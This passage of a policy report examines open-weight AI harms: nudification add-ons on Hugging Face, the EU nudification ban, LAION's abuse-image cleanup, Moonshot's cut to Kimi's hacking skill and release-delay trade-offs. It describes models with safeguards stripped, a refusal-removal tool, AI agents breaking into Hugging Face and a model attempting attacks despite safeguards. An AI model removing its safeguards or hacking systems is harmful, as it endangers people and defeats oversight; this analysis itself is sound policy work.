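This archiving is some of the clearest evidence that volunteers will work to preserve access, because it shows what they did rather than what they told an interviewer. They spent their own time saving models that a platform had decided to stop hosting, many of which other people had made. Some probably had innocent reasons, such as wanting to make memes of a footballer or not wanting to lose months of their own work. But the archive kept all the models together, including models of women who had never agreed to them. The archivists may not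 have been typical, since most of the hobbyists Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to act firmly against seriously harmful models.

If all 5,000 models came from the 35,000 that the Oxford researchers counted, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same models, and the archivists may have kept others privately.

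### Nudification tools that broke the rules

Hugging Face's response to such models has depended heavily on journalists. In July 2025, reporters sent the company links to tools for making deepfake pornography of celebrities, including some who looked like teenagers. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the tools and didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most.

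Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, describes a single user with more than a dozen tools for making nude images of well-known people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Each tool was a small add-on file that adjusts an image model to draw a particular person. The filenames showed that the add-ons were for a model that mainly produces pornography, and none had an age restriction. Most of the users identified in the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone.

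In these cases, the purpose was clear from the filename and the policy already banned it, so no one had to guess how people might use a general-purpose tool. Hugging Face stores millions of models and can't examine them all by hand, but it could automatically search filenames for famous people's names alongside the name of a pornographic model, much as 10a Labs searched for uncensored models. This search would miss models with vaguer names, but customers would also have more trouble finding them.

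### Image editors on Hugging Face's own service

Hugging Face has more control when people run models in a web browser through its Spaces service. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked most relevant on 25 June 2026. The researchers gave the models behind these Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture with her topless. Seven of the nine top models produced it, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

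AI Forensics also monitored users' requests and classed 73% as sexual. In 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, the user sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Almost all of these targeted women, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the finished images. These figures are for the Spaces that AI Forensics studied, and other parts of the site may attract very different requests.

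The argument that volunteers lose control of their work is weak for Hugging Face Spaces. Someone who downloads an image editor can remove its filter and work in private, as the deepfake developers pointed out, but someone who uses a Space sends the picture to a computer that another party controls. The volunteer who built the Space could check each request or image, and Hugging Face could require this. People could still fork the Space, but anyone who wanted an unfiltered version would have to run it somewhere else.

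### Models advertised for hacking

The policy on hacking is harder to apply because it depends on what a model was designed for, and removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that the maker wanted to attack anyone. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. Another version of GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, and people could download it after accepting some conditions. Its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another volunteer's version also stayed up, even though the volunteer's description said it was built for offensive security and had produced working ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had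 removed one model and not the others.

One possible reason is that the removed model's title made its purpose obvious. If the platform judges models by how their makers describe them, a volunteer can avoid removal by changing the description and keeping the same weights. The new wording might still do some good by making it harder for criminals to tell which model suits them, but the model would be just as capable.

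Judging models by what they can do would catch more of them, but it would also catch tools that defenders rely on. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on American models obstructed its defence and it turned to Chinese open-source AI. Having needed a more permissive model in an emergency, the company has a good reason not to ban all of them, though it has less reason to host one that comes with a description of the ransomware it can write.

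The chipmaker Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. Stokel-Walker wrote of the purchase as done in November, but Huang's announcement covers only the agreement. Huang said the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models and would remain open to "every model builder". Nvidia could easily pay for more moderators, but it also sells the chips that people use to run models, so it benefits when many models are available.

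### The EU ban on nudification

Governments have begun to set some of the limits themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The call for new rules grew after misuse of a company's product, not a volunteer's. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls after it gained picture-editing features in late 2025.

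The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, according to the legal text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court.

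The ban covers more than apps built for undressing people. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that a provider can't put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, so a general image editor may break the law if its maker did nothing to prevent abuse. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists refusal training and checks on requests and outputs among the available safeguards. Someone who runs an online service can use all of these, but someone who publishes weights can train the model to refuse without being able to make other people keep the refusals or check what they do at home. It is therefore much harder to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard for open-weight models.

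### Does the ban reach volunteers?

The EU AI Act doesn't automatically exempt volunteers. Its definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, includes a "natural or legal person", so one hobbyist can be a provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU who place systems on the EU market. The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI doesn't cover banned practices.

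The ban may still miss much of what hobbyists do. It covers AI systems, but an add-on that draws a particular person does nothing until someone combines it with an image model and a program to run it. The Act, as passed in 2024, also counts a system as available on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company's free app can meet that test, but a hobbyist's free upload may not. The Act as passed also exempts individuals from users' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

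Suppose a hobbyist in the Netherlands uploads an add-on that draws a television presenter naked, and the owner of a website in Cyprus charges people to use the add-on. The ban clearly covers the website's owner. The hobbyist could argue that the add-on isn't a complete system and that nobody paid for it. Someone who downloads the add-on and makes pictures at home might rely on the exemption for personal use, although other laws may forbid the pictures. A volunteer who builds a working image editor on Spaces is in a weaker position than the hobbyist, because visitors can use the editor as it stands.

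In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU to make the ban cover misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they weren't confident it would. The official interpretation may become clearer soon, as the European Commission is inviting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop people from finding nudification apps through their services. It did not name Hugging Face. If regulators held Hugging Face responsible for a Space, the maximum fine would depend on the company's size. Transformer reports that Hugging Face's annualized revenue was about $100 million in June. If it qualified as a smaller company, the maximum would be 7% of its turnover, or about $7 million. If regulators treated Nvidia and Hugging Face as one business,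 the maximum would be far higher.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online in the EU on the first afternoon of its ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. The only one that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but this exception fits the prediction that European authorities will find it easier to close sites based in Europe.

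### What removals achieve

Removing a model doesn't affect the copies people already have. Volunteers also routinely repackage uncensored models, so if Hugging Face deletes only the original, anyone can search for the repackaged versions. The Civitai archive shows that volunteers will organise to save models when they have warning. Immediate removal would have made this harder, but it would have been unfair to people who had followed the old rules.

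Removal makes models harder to find. If only one in seven of the models of real people moved to Hugging Face, somebody looking for a model of a particular person would often have had to ask in a private chat server or train one. The low success rate of requests on 4chan suggests that asking strangers works much less well than searching a catalogue.

Deleting a harmful model soon after upload prevents more downloads, because new models tend to attract their users early. Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads over its lifetime, 700 of them in the first month. Deleting it after a year might prevent only a few dozen downloads, while a check on the day of upload could prevent nearly all 1,000. Hugging Face often acted only after journalists had sent it a list, so many of the downloads had probably already happened. Banning the account would also have stopped the user from uploading more models from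 it, though they could have opened another.

Removing a model may protect obscure people better than famous ones. Fans keep many copies of a model of a film star, but perhaps only a few people have downloaded one of a local teacher, so deleting it may stop anyone else from finding it. However, the person most likely to harm the teacher, such as a former partner, may have made the model, and deleting the published copy won't remove theirs.

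Search engines can undo some of the benefit. Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament across 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages from sites that were offline, for instance because the authorities had seized them. These listings no longer led to an image but still tied a politician's name to pornography. The researchers want search engines to automatically remove all of a seized site's pages from their results.

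Strict rules may also push the worst activity to places that are harder for outsiders to watch. One of the eleven platforms Gorwa and Veale compared let users pass files directly to each other, had no content policy and didn't indicate which country it was based in, so there was nobody obvious to send a complaint to. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes people on 4chan using open-source tools to make sexual images of ordinary individuals as well as celebrities. But such places reach fewer people than a site with 18 million users. Driving abuse to them is a real drawback of removing models, but not usually a good reason to leave a harmful model on the largest platform.

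None of these figures show how many abusive images people made before and after a removal, which would be the best test. Copies and visits are only a substitute, and changes in the technology make them harder to interpret. Civitai banned models of particular people, which users once needed to get a convincing likeness, but the image editors that AI Forensics tested need only one photograph. Deleting models of named people does little to stop someone who has such an editor. Checking pictures on Spaces would stop people who rely on the platform to run the editor because they have no powerful computer of their own.

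## Are volunteers less careful than companies that release open models?

Platforms mostly deal with harmful models after somebody has uploaded them, so preventing harm depends heavily on how careful developers are before release. Some open communities have held work back, and some companies have published models with few safeguards, although volunteers may seem more likely to be careless because nobody pays them to check their work and many of them are anonymous.

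### Research communities that set rules

BigCode, a research community, trained StarCoder, the code-writing model whose use restrictions seldom carried over to applications. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report that BigCode's working group on law, ethics and governance decided not to publish a collection of malicious code, though security researchers might have found it useful. They also say BigCode always chose the more responsible option, even if this might limit adoption or future research.

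BigCode became more careful over time. In October 2022 it published The Stack, a huge collection of programs from GitHub. *The Stack* (2022) acknowledges that nobody had fully scanned the collection for malicious software. A scanner on Hugging Face later flagged 654 files as unsafe, and BigCode removed them before releasing the version used to train StarCoder. For the next model, the team ran antivirus software on the training data and removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

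Withholding the malicious code was a modest precaution. Much of it presumably came from public GitHub pages, where a determined attacker could still look for it. Li and colleagues admit that StarCoder might also be able to write malicious software. BigCode relied on a licence clause forbidding this, which is a weak safeguard. BigCode held back a by-product but published the model, much as EleutherAI's researchers later withheld a dataset but released the models trained on it.

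BigCode's members also weren't typical volunteers. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led the project, and that participants needed a professional research background. The project had 675 participants by May 2023. The two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and volunteers gave at least as much time. Some of these volunteers may have done the work as part of their jobs elsewhere.

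Company money paid for some of the precautions. To stop StarCoder from repeating people's names, email addresses and passwords, BigCode needed a program that could find them in the training data. Hugging Face spent $39,000 to have 1,399 people in 35 countries mark examples in 12,000 files, and BigCode used the examples to train the program. Few hobbyists could afford this, however much they cared about privacy.

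BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, put more of its effort into agreeing on principles. *BigScience* (2022) describes a project-wide ethical charter, a responsible AI licence and a week in which 30 legal scholars studied the relevant law in different countries. *Stronger Together* (2023) explains that the charter covered all the project's activities and was the starting point for its more specific ethical and legal documents. Members also used the charter when deciding how to manage the training data, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023). This is good evidence that they thought about harm before publishing, but it doesn't show how safe BLOOM was.

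### LAION withdraws its dataset

LAION is a German non-profit that builds open datasets for AI research. One of them, LAION-5B, listed links to 5.8 billion captioned images, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION immediately withdrew the dataset and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

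LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION compared these with fingerprints of the images in its dataset, so nobody had to open the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and published a new version in August 2024.

It also removed about 65 million other links, 1.1% of the total, that its filters flagged as suspicious. This made it safer for other people to clean their own copies. Anyone with the old dataset can delete the links missing from the new one, but can't tell which few of the millions of removed links were illegal.

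LAION could probably have prevented most of the problem by setting a strict limit on the score from an automatic filter, which had rated the great majority of the abuse images above 0.95 out of 1 for being unsafe. The organisation also knew that its filters might miss some. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The new method relies on fingerprints, so it can't identify abuse images that the child protection organisations have never seen.

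LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist a day before they were published, though Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that researchers should tell developers first, as they do with security flaws. The request is reasonable because an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

Runway, a company in New York, was much slower to act. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work but also wanted developers to withdraw models trained on the old data. Runway kept an old version of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face until late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. Stanford had called that version the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway said it had planned to retire the model because nobody was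 actively maintaining it, but it removed the model days after a Berkeley researcher asked why people could still download it.

LAION may have had a stronger incentive to act, because the report was about its dataset and distributing links to illegal images could have put it at legal risk. Even so, the episode doesn't fit the assumption that companies are more careful than non-profits.

### What supporters of openness agree on

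Some supporters of open AI have tried to make it safer. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 people in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Its writers include people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, as well as academics and members of civil society groups.

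They concluded that openness can improve safety because outsiders can examine models and adapt safeguards to different languages and cultures. They also found serious gaps. Few safety tests covered languages other than English or models that handle images, and developers had only limited defences against hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. People harmed by AI had little say in how developers responded. The group's five research priorities were wider participation, filters that can adapt to new uses, shared safety tools, safeguards for agents, and a fuller account of possible harms.

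François and colleagues also point out that people who use a closed model through a company's service usually get some filters with it, while developers who build on an open model have to choose their own tools, which often don't work together. Some apparent carelessness may therefore result from inconvenience. Better tools would help developers who want safeguards, but they wouldn't stop people who deliberately remove them.

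The participants were unlikely to conclude that openness was a mistake. In 2023, Mozilla and Columbia had organised a letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

Another workshop revealed more disagreement. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75 people registered for the workshop. About 55% were academics, 20% came from non-profits or civil society groups, 15% from industry and 9% from government. The organisers chose not to seek consensus. One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".

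Some participants didn't want open developers to face higher ethical expectations than closed ones, because this could discourage people from contributing. Equal expectations would be fair if mistakes were equally easy to correct, but developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to expect more care from open developers before publication, whether they are volunteers or companies.

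Neither event provides much evidence about hobbyists. The workshop's figures include no separate count of them, and the Columbia group was mostly researchers, engineers and policy specialists.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately made the model worse at hacking before publishing its weights. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while trying to preserve general coding skills.

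Moonshot then tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws and compared it with a similar version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
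| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved about 2.4 times as many tasks as its predecessor. Removing material about attacks has a limited effect if a model also learns to attack from ordinary programming.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. The marginal risk on this test was fairly small. But this standard is weak if every company adopts it, because whenever one publishes a more capable model, the others can catch up and still say they haven't extended the frontier.

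Moonshot may also have had political reasons to be careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software. Moonshot must have started filtering its data before then, but it may have expected such rules. It was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

Moonshot took weaker precautions with its previous release, Kimi K3, than with the version that followed about three months later. The US standards agency NIST tested K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026. Forkast described an evaluation in which K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway, though this doesn't prove that it had failed to test K3.

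In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's frank account of the cuts unusual for a model launch. Other companies may do similar work without publishing it, so a short announcement isn't evidence that a company did little testing. The early Mistral model that came without safeguards is a clearer example of a company taking few precautions.

### Comparing like with like

These cases show that neither group is always more careful, but they don't show which is more careful on average. BigCode, LAION and Moonshot are well known partly because they did something unusual, and they published different things. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers would need a random sample of models with similar abilities, half from volunteers and half from companies. They would then check what each developer tested, removed and disclosed before release, and how people later misused the models.

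Sokhansanj's test, in which altered models complied with far more unsafe requests than unaltered ones, is closer to a direct comparison. But he looked for uncensored models, so his sample can't represent volunteers in general. The test also measured only whether models complied. The capabilities that make a compliant model dangerous came mostly from the companies that trained the original models.

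Volunteers may also be less thorough even if they are just as concerned about safety. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety work requires sustained investment, which volunteer communities can't reliably provide. One of them co-founded LAION, so this is partly an insider's view. They add that developers make many decisions affecting safety while choosing the training data, and that these decisions are final by the time the weights are released. Volunteers who adapt a company's model have no part in them.

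Money doesn't guarantee care, as Runway's delay shows. But BigCode suggests that volunteers will take on substantial safety work when an organisation gives them a budget, a structure and people with the right expertise. A hobbyist with none of these may share BigCode's concerns but still publish an untested model.

### The letter against banning open weights

Companies and volunteers also took the same side in a political dispute in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights.

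The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral, along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by 2 August. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that later signatories included OpenAI and Google.

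*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face has used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself, which gives some support to the first argument.

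Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban and wouldn't support one, but he wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release. His position is closer to the letter's than it might seem. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions", and a testing requirement would restrict only models that failed, though the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as failure.

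Many signatories stood to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips used to run models, and two months later it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that want cheap models to build on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI does, so its later signature is harder to explain by self-interest. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions whether the industry's support is genuine. It quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying "We really believe in access", but he did not openly oppose a ban.

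The letter's arguments are mainly about competition, cost and American leadership. It mentions start-ups, universities and public institutions, but not hobbyists. Someone who wants a computer that obeys its owner has little in common with a company that wants cheaper software, although both would oppose a ban. Their interests also overlap more directly, since the two companies that led BigCode signed the letter, as did Andreessen Horowitz, which had paid for some of Hartford's computing.

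### Who profits from the language of openness?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker have argued that large firms use talk of openness to strengthen their position. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, explain that when a company publishes a model or a programming tool, outside developers can improve it and build products around it. The company benefits from their work and can influence which technical standards become normal, while keeping the computing power and data that others would need to compete. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, which Meta originally developed and which is widely used to build models. Whoever controls such a toolkit can shape how other people design and test their systems.

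Volunteers may help companies whose power they want to reduce. Tan and colleagues warn that contributors who think they are building shared infrastructure may be "fueling a pipeline that concentrates power", because companies with closed models can also use the contributors' tests, datasets and training techniques.

Volunteers also benefit from the exchange, since they get models they could never have trained themselves, and those models put some pressure on closed companies' prices. But the argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a company presents its commercial interests as a defence of volunteers' freedom. Smith and colleagues add that people have legitimate reasons to prefer different degrees of openness, which makes it easy for a company to defend whatever degree suits it as the responsible choice.

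### Why both groups resist liability

Proposals from Smith and colleagues' workshop included a "Safe harbor for open developers", which would protect them from legal penalties for releasing models, and a "Liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". Volunteers and companies both have reason to prefer the safe harbour, because neither can see or control what people do with a model on their own computers.

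Volunteers and companies face different legal risks, though. A single claim could ruin a volunteer, even if the victim had little hope of collecting the money. A company is worth suing because it can pay, and a popular model could lead to thousands of claims. Alibaba, for instance, would not want to be liable for more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen that other people made. A large company might still cope better with strict liability than its smaller rivals, since it can pay for lawyers and insurance.

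Some people who have never published a model also worry about liability. BigCode let programmers remove their code from its dataset and asked those who did why. Hughes and colleagues report a recurring concern that somebody might trace a model's output back to a programmer's code and hold the programmer legally responsible.

A developer's liability depends heavily on what counts as "foreseeable" harm. Someone who publishes an add-on for undressing a named actress can easily foresee the harm. BigCode's licence for StarCoder bans using the model to write ransomware, so BigCode clearly foresaw that somebody might, even though it couldn't have known who. If foreseeing a misuse were enough to make a developer liable, almost nobody could safely publish a general-purpose model. A court would also need to ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

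Liability could even discourage testing. A victim might use Moonshot's published score of 81% to help prove that the company knew its model could hack, whereas a developer who had never tested could claim ignorance. A safe harbour only for developers who test their models and publish the results would remove this problem. It would suit companies better than hobbyists, unless somebody provided a test that hobbyists could afford.

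### Is belief in neutral tools peculiar to volunteers?

The deepfake developers who compared their program to paint were volunteers, but professionals also disagree about who is to blame for misuse. Solaiman cites a finding that only about half of language processing researchers held developers responsible for misuse. The others didn't necessarily believe that tools are neutral, since some may have thought that a tool was dangerous but that governments or users should deal with it. We can't tell from this finding whether hobbyists would answer differently, but it suggests that reluctance to accept responsibility isn't peculiar to volunteers. Widder and Nafus found similar reluctance among people who worked for companies.

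The US government's cybersecurity agency has made a related argument. François and colleagues quote it as saying that most security experts think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who can often get the tools anyway. The deepfake developers likewise said that abusers could use a rival program. The argument is stronger for security tools, because defenders can use them to find and fix the flaws that attackers exploit, whereas a deepfake program gives no comparable protection to a woman whose face appears in a fake video.

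François and colleagues distinguish between a system designed to do harm, which they compare to a weapon, and a general-purpose system, which they compare to a hammer that can be misused. This distinction is more useful than calling every model a neutral tool, but a developer can turn a general-purpose model into one designed to do harm. A company released GLM-5.3 as a general-purpose model, and a volunteer then altered it and advertised the result for offensive hacking. The volunteer gave it a harmful purpose, but most of its ability came from the company, which had published it in a form that anyone could alter.

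## Does holding back a release prevent harm, and what does it cost?

The volunteer who altered GLM-5.3 for offensive hacking could have kept the result private, but someone else might have published a similar version within days. Many volunteers conclude from cases like this that holding back a release is pointless. Some add that open access does more good than harm, which would make even an effective restriction a mistake. Both claims depend on what people could already do before a release, how soon a substitute would appear, and what everyone else would lose by waiting.

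### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, older software and closed models. If a model's answer about a virus only repeats Wikipedia, it adds almost no marginal risk, even if it looks alarming.

The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues tried out on two kinds of misuse.

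| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, often targeting people they know |
| Harm without open models | Attackers already had free tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
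| Evidence of added harm | None known in early 2024 | Many real cases, including images made by non-experts |
| Can defences adapt? | Yes, because defenders can use the same models | Poorly, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools than attackers | People will go on misusing models already published |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

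The method has a weakness when many people apply it in turn. Each release becomes part of what already exists, so a hundred developers can each truthfully say they added very little. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

### The case for waiting

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that open source had done much more good than harm so far. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because those models could help people build biological weapons or attack essential services.

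Their argument relies on a difference between programs and models. Users have a good reason to install a security fix for a program, because it protects them. A safety update for a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version. Fixes for models also tend to be partial, since developers don't fully understand how the models work.

Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could often have found it anyway and a patch can fix it completely. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing very capable models would help attackers more. One of their tests is "counterfactual possession", or how likely attackers are to get the same ability without the release. This is close to Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk.

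The two groups differ mainly over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before anyone concludes that open models are dangerous, while Seger and colleagues want a thorough risk assessment before a release that nobody can reverse. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when early harms would be small and people could respond to them, but it is a poor policy for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic.

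Seger and colleagues also suggest offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards then, that is a sign that releasing the weights may be unsafe, because people who download the model could remove them all. Few volunteers could afford to run such a service.

### How much does a delay prevent?

Suppose a volunteer has written a program that copies a person's voice from a short recording. The figures here are invented. If she publishes it, criminals will use it for 100 frauds in the first year, at a steady rate. If she doesn't, there is an 80% chance that somebody else will publish an equally good program after six months, and a 20% chance that nobody will that year.

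Criminals commit 50 frauds if an equal program appears halfway through the year, and none if no such program appears. With an 80% chance that one appears, the expected number is 40 (0.8 × 50), compared with 100 if the program is released, so holding back prevents an expected 60. More generally, if *p* is the chance that an equal program appears and *t* is the fraction of the year that passes first, holding back prevents an expected 100 × (1 − *p*(1 − *t*)) frauds. If an equal program already exists, *p* is 1 and *t* is 0, so holding back prevents none.

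The program would also let 300 people who are losing their speech to illness keep a copy of their own voice. If they too would start using it at a steady rate, holding it back means that 180 of them go without it that year. The delay therefore reduces the benefits by 60%, the same proportion as the frauds. Because a likely substitute makes the volunteer's decision matter less to both the patients and the victims, it isn't a reason to publish. She still has to judge whether the program does more good than harm.

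She could improve the balance by giving the program to hospitals, which could reach 200 of the patients. Of the other 100, 60 would go without. She could also warn the banks. Suppose they need six months to introduce checks that stop half of all such frauds. Publishing at once would lead to 50 frauds before the checks and 25 afterwards, while waiting would carry an 80% chance of 25 frauds, or an expected 20.

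| Invented case | Frauds if she publishes | Frauds if she holds back | Frauds prevented | Patients who go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal program already exists | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One will probably appear after six months | 100 | 40 | 60 | 180 |
| The same, but hospitals get the program | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, and banks introduce checks | 75 | 20 | 55 | 60 |

Real abuses wouldn't happen at a steady rate, and nobody would know *p* in advance. But the example shows which facts matter, and there is some evidence about each.

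### How long copying takes

EleutherAI thought that OpenAI had already done nearly all the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper in 2020. But OpenAI withheld the model's weights, training code and data, and outside researchers couldn't get the weights of a model that size until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years later.

The missing code explains little of this delay. By one estimate, publishing it would have brought EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B forward by about two months (likely range one to six) and OPT-175B by only about two weeks. Collecting suitable training data delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another month. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that computing power and expertise were much greater obstacles. Anyone with GPT-3's weights could have skipped the training. The claim that holding back a release is futile is therefore more convincing for ideas and code than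 for a large trained model.

The delay has since become much shorter. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. In the invented example, holding back a release would prevent 33 of the 100 frauds if a substitute were certain to appear after four months, and 50 if it were certain to appear after six.

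Most volunteers alter published models, and another volunteer could often make the same changes in an afternoon. Even so, one person's release may matter. Hobbyists already knew how to remove refusals, but new uncensored models appeared almost four times as fast after Weidmann released his tool. This doesn't prove that his release mattered, because somebody else might soon have written a similar tool, and more uncensored models don't necessarily lead to more abuse.

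### Sexual images and video

In April 2022 OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted service, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, whose training data included sexual images and whose safety filter users could easily switch off. Other developers soon released software that could train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photographs, and models derived from Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

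The main American centre for reporting child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The increase is too large to dismiss, although the total includes other offences, such as writing guides to grooming, and people may have become better at recognising AI's involvement.

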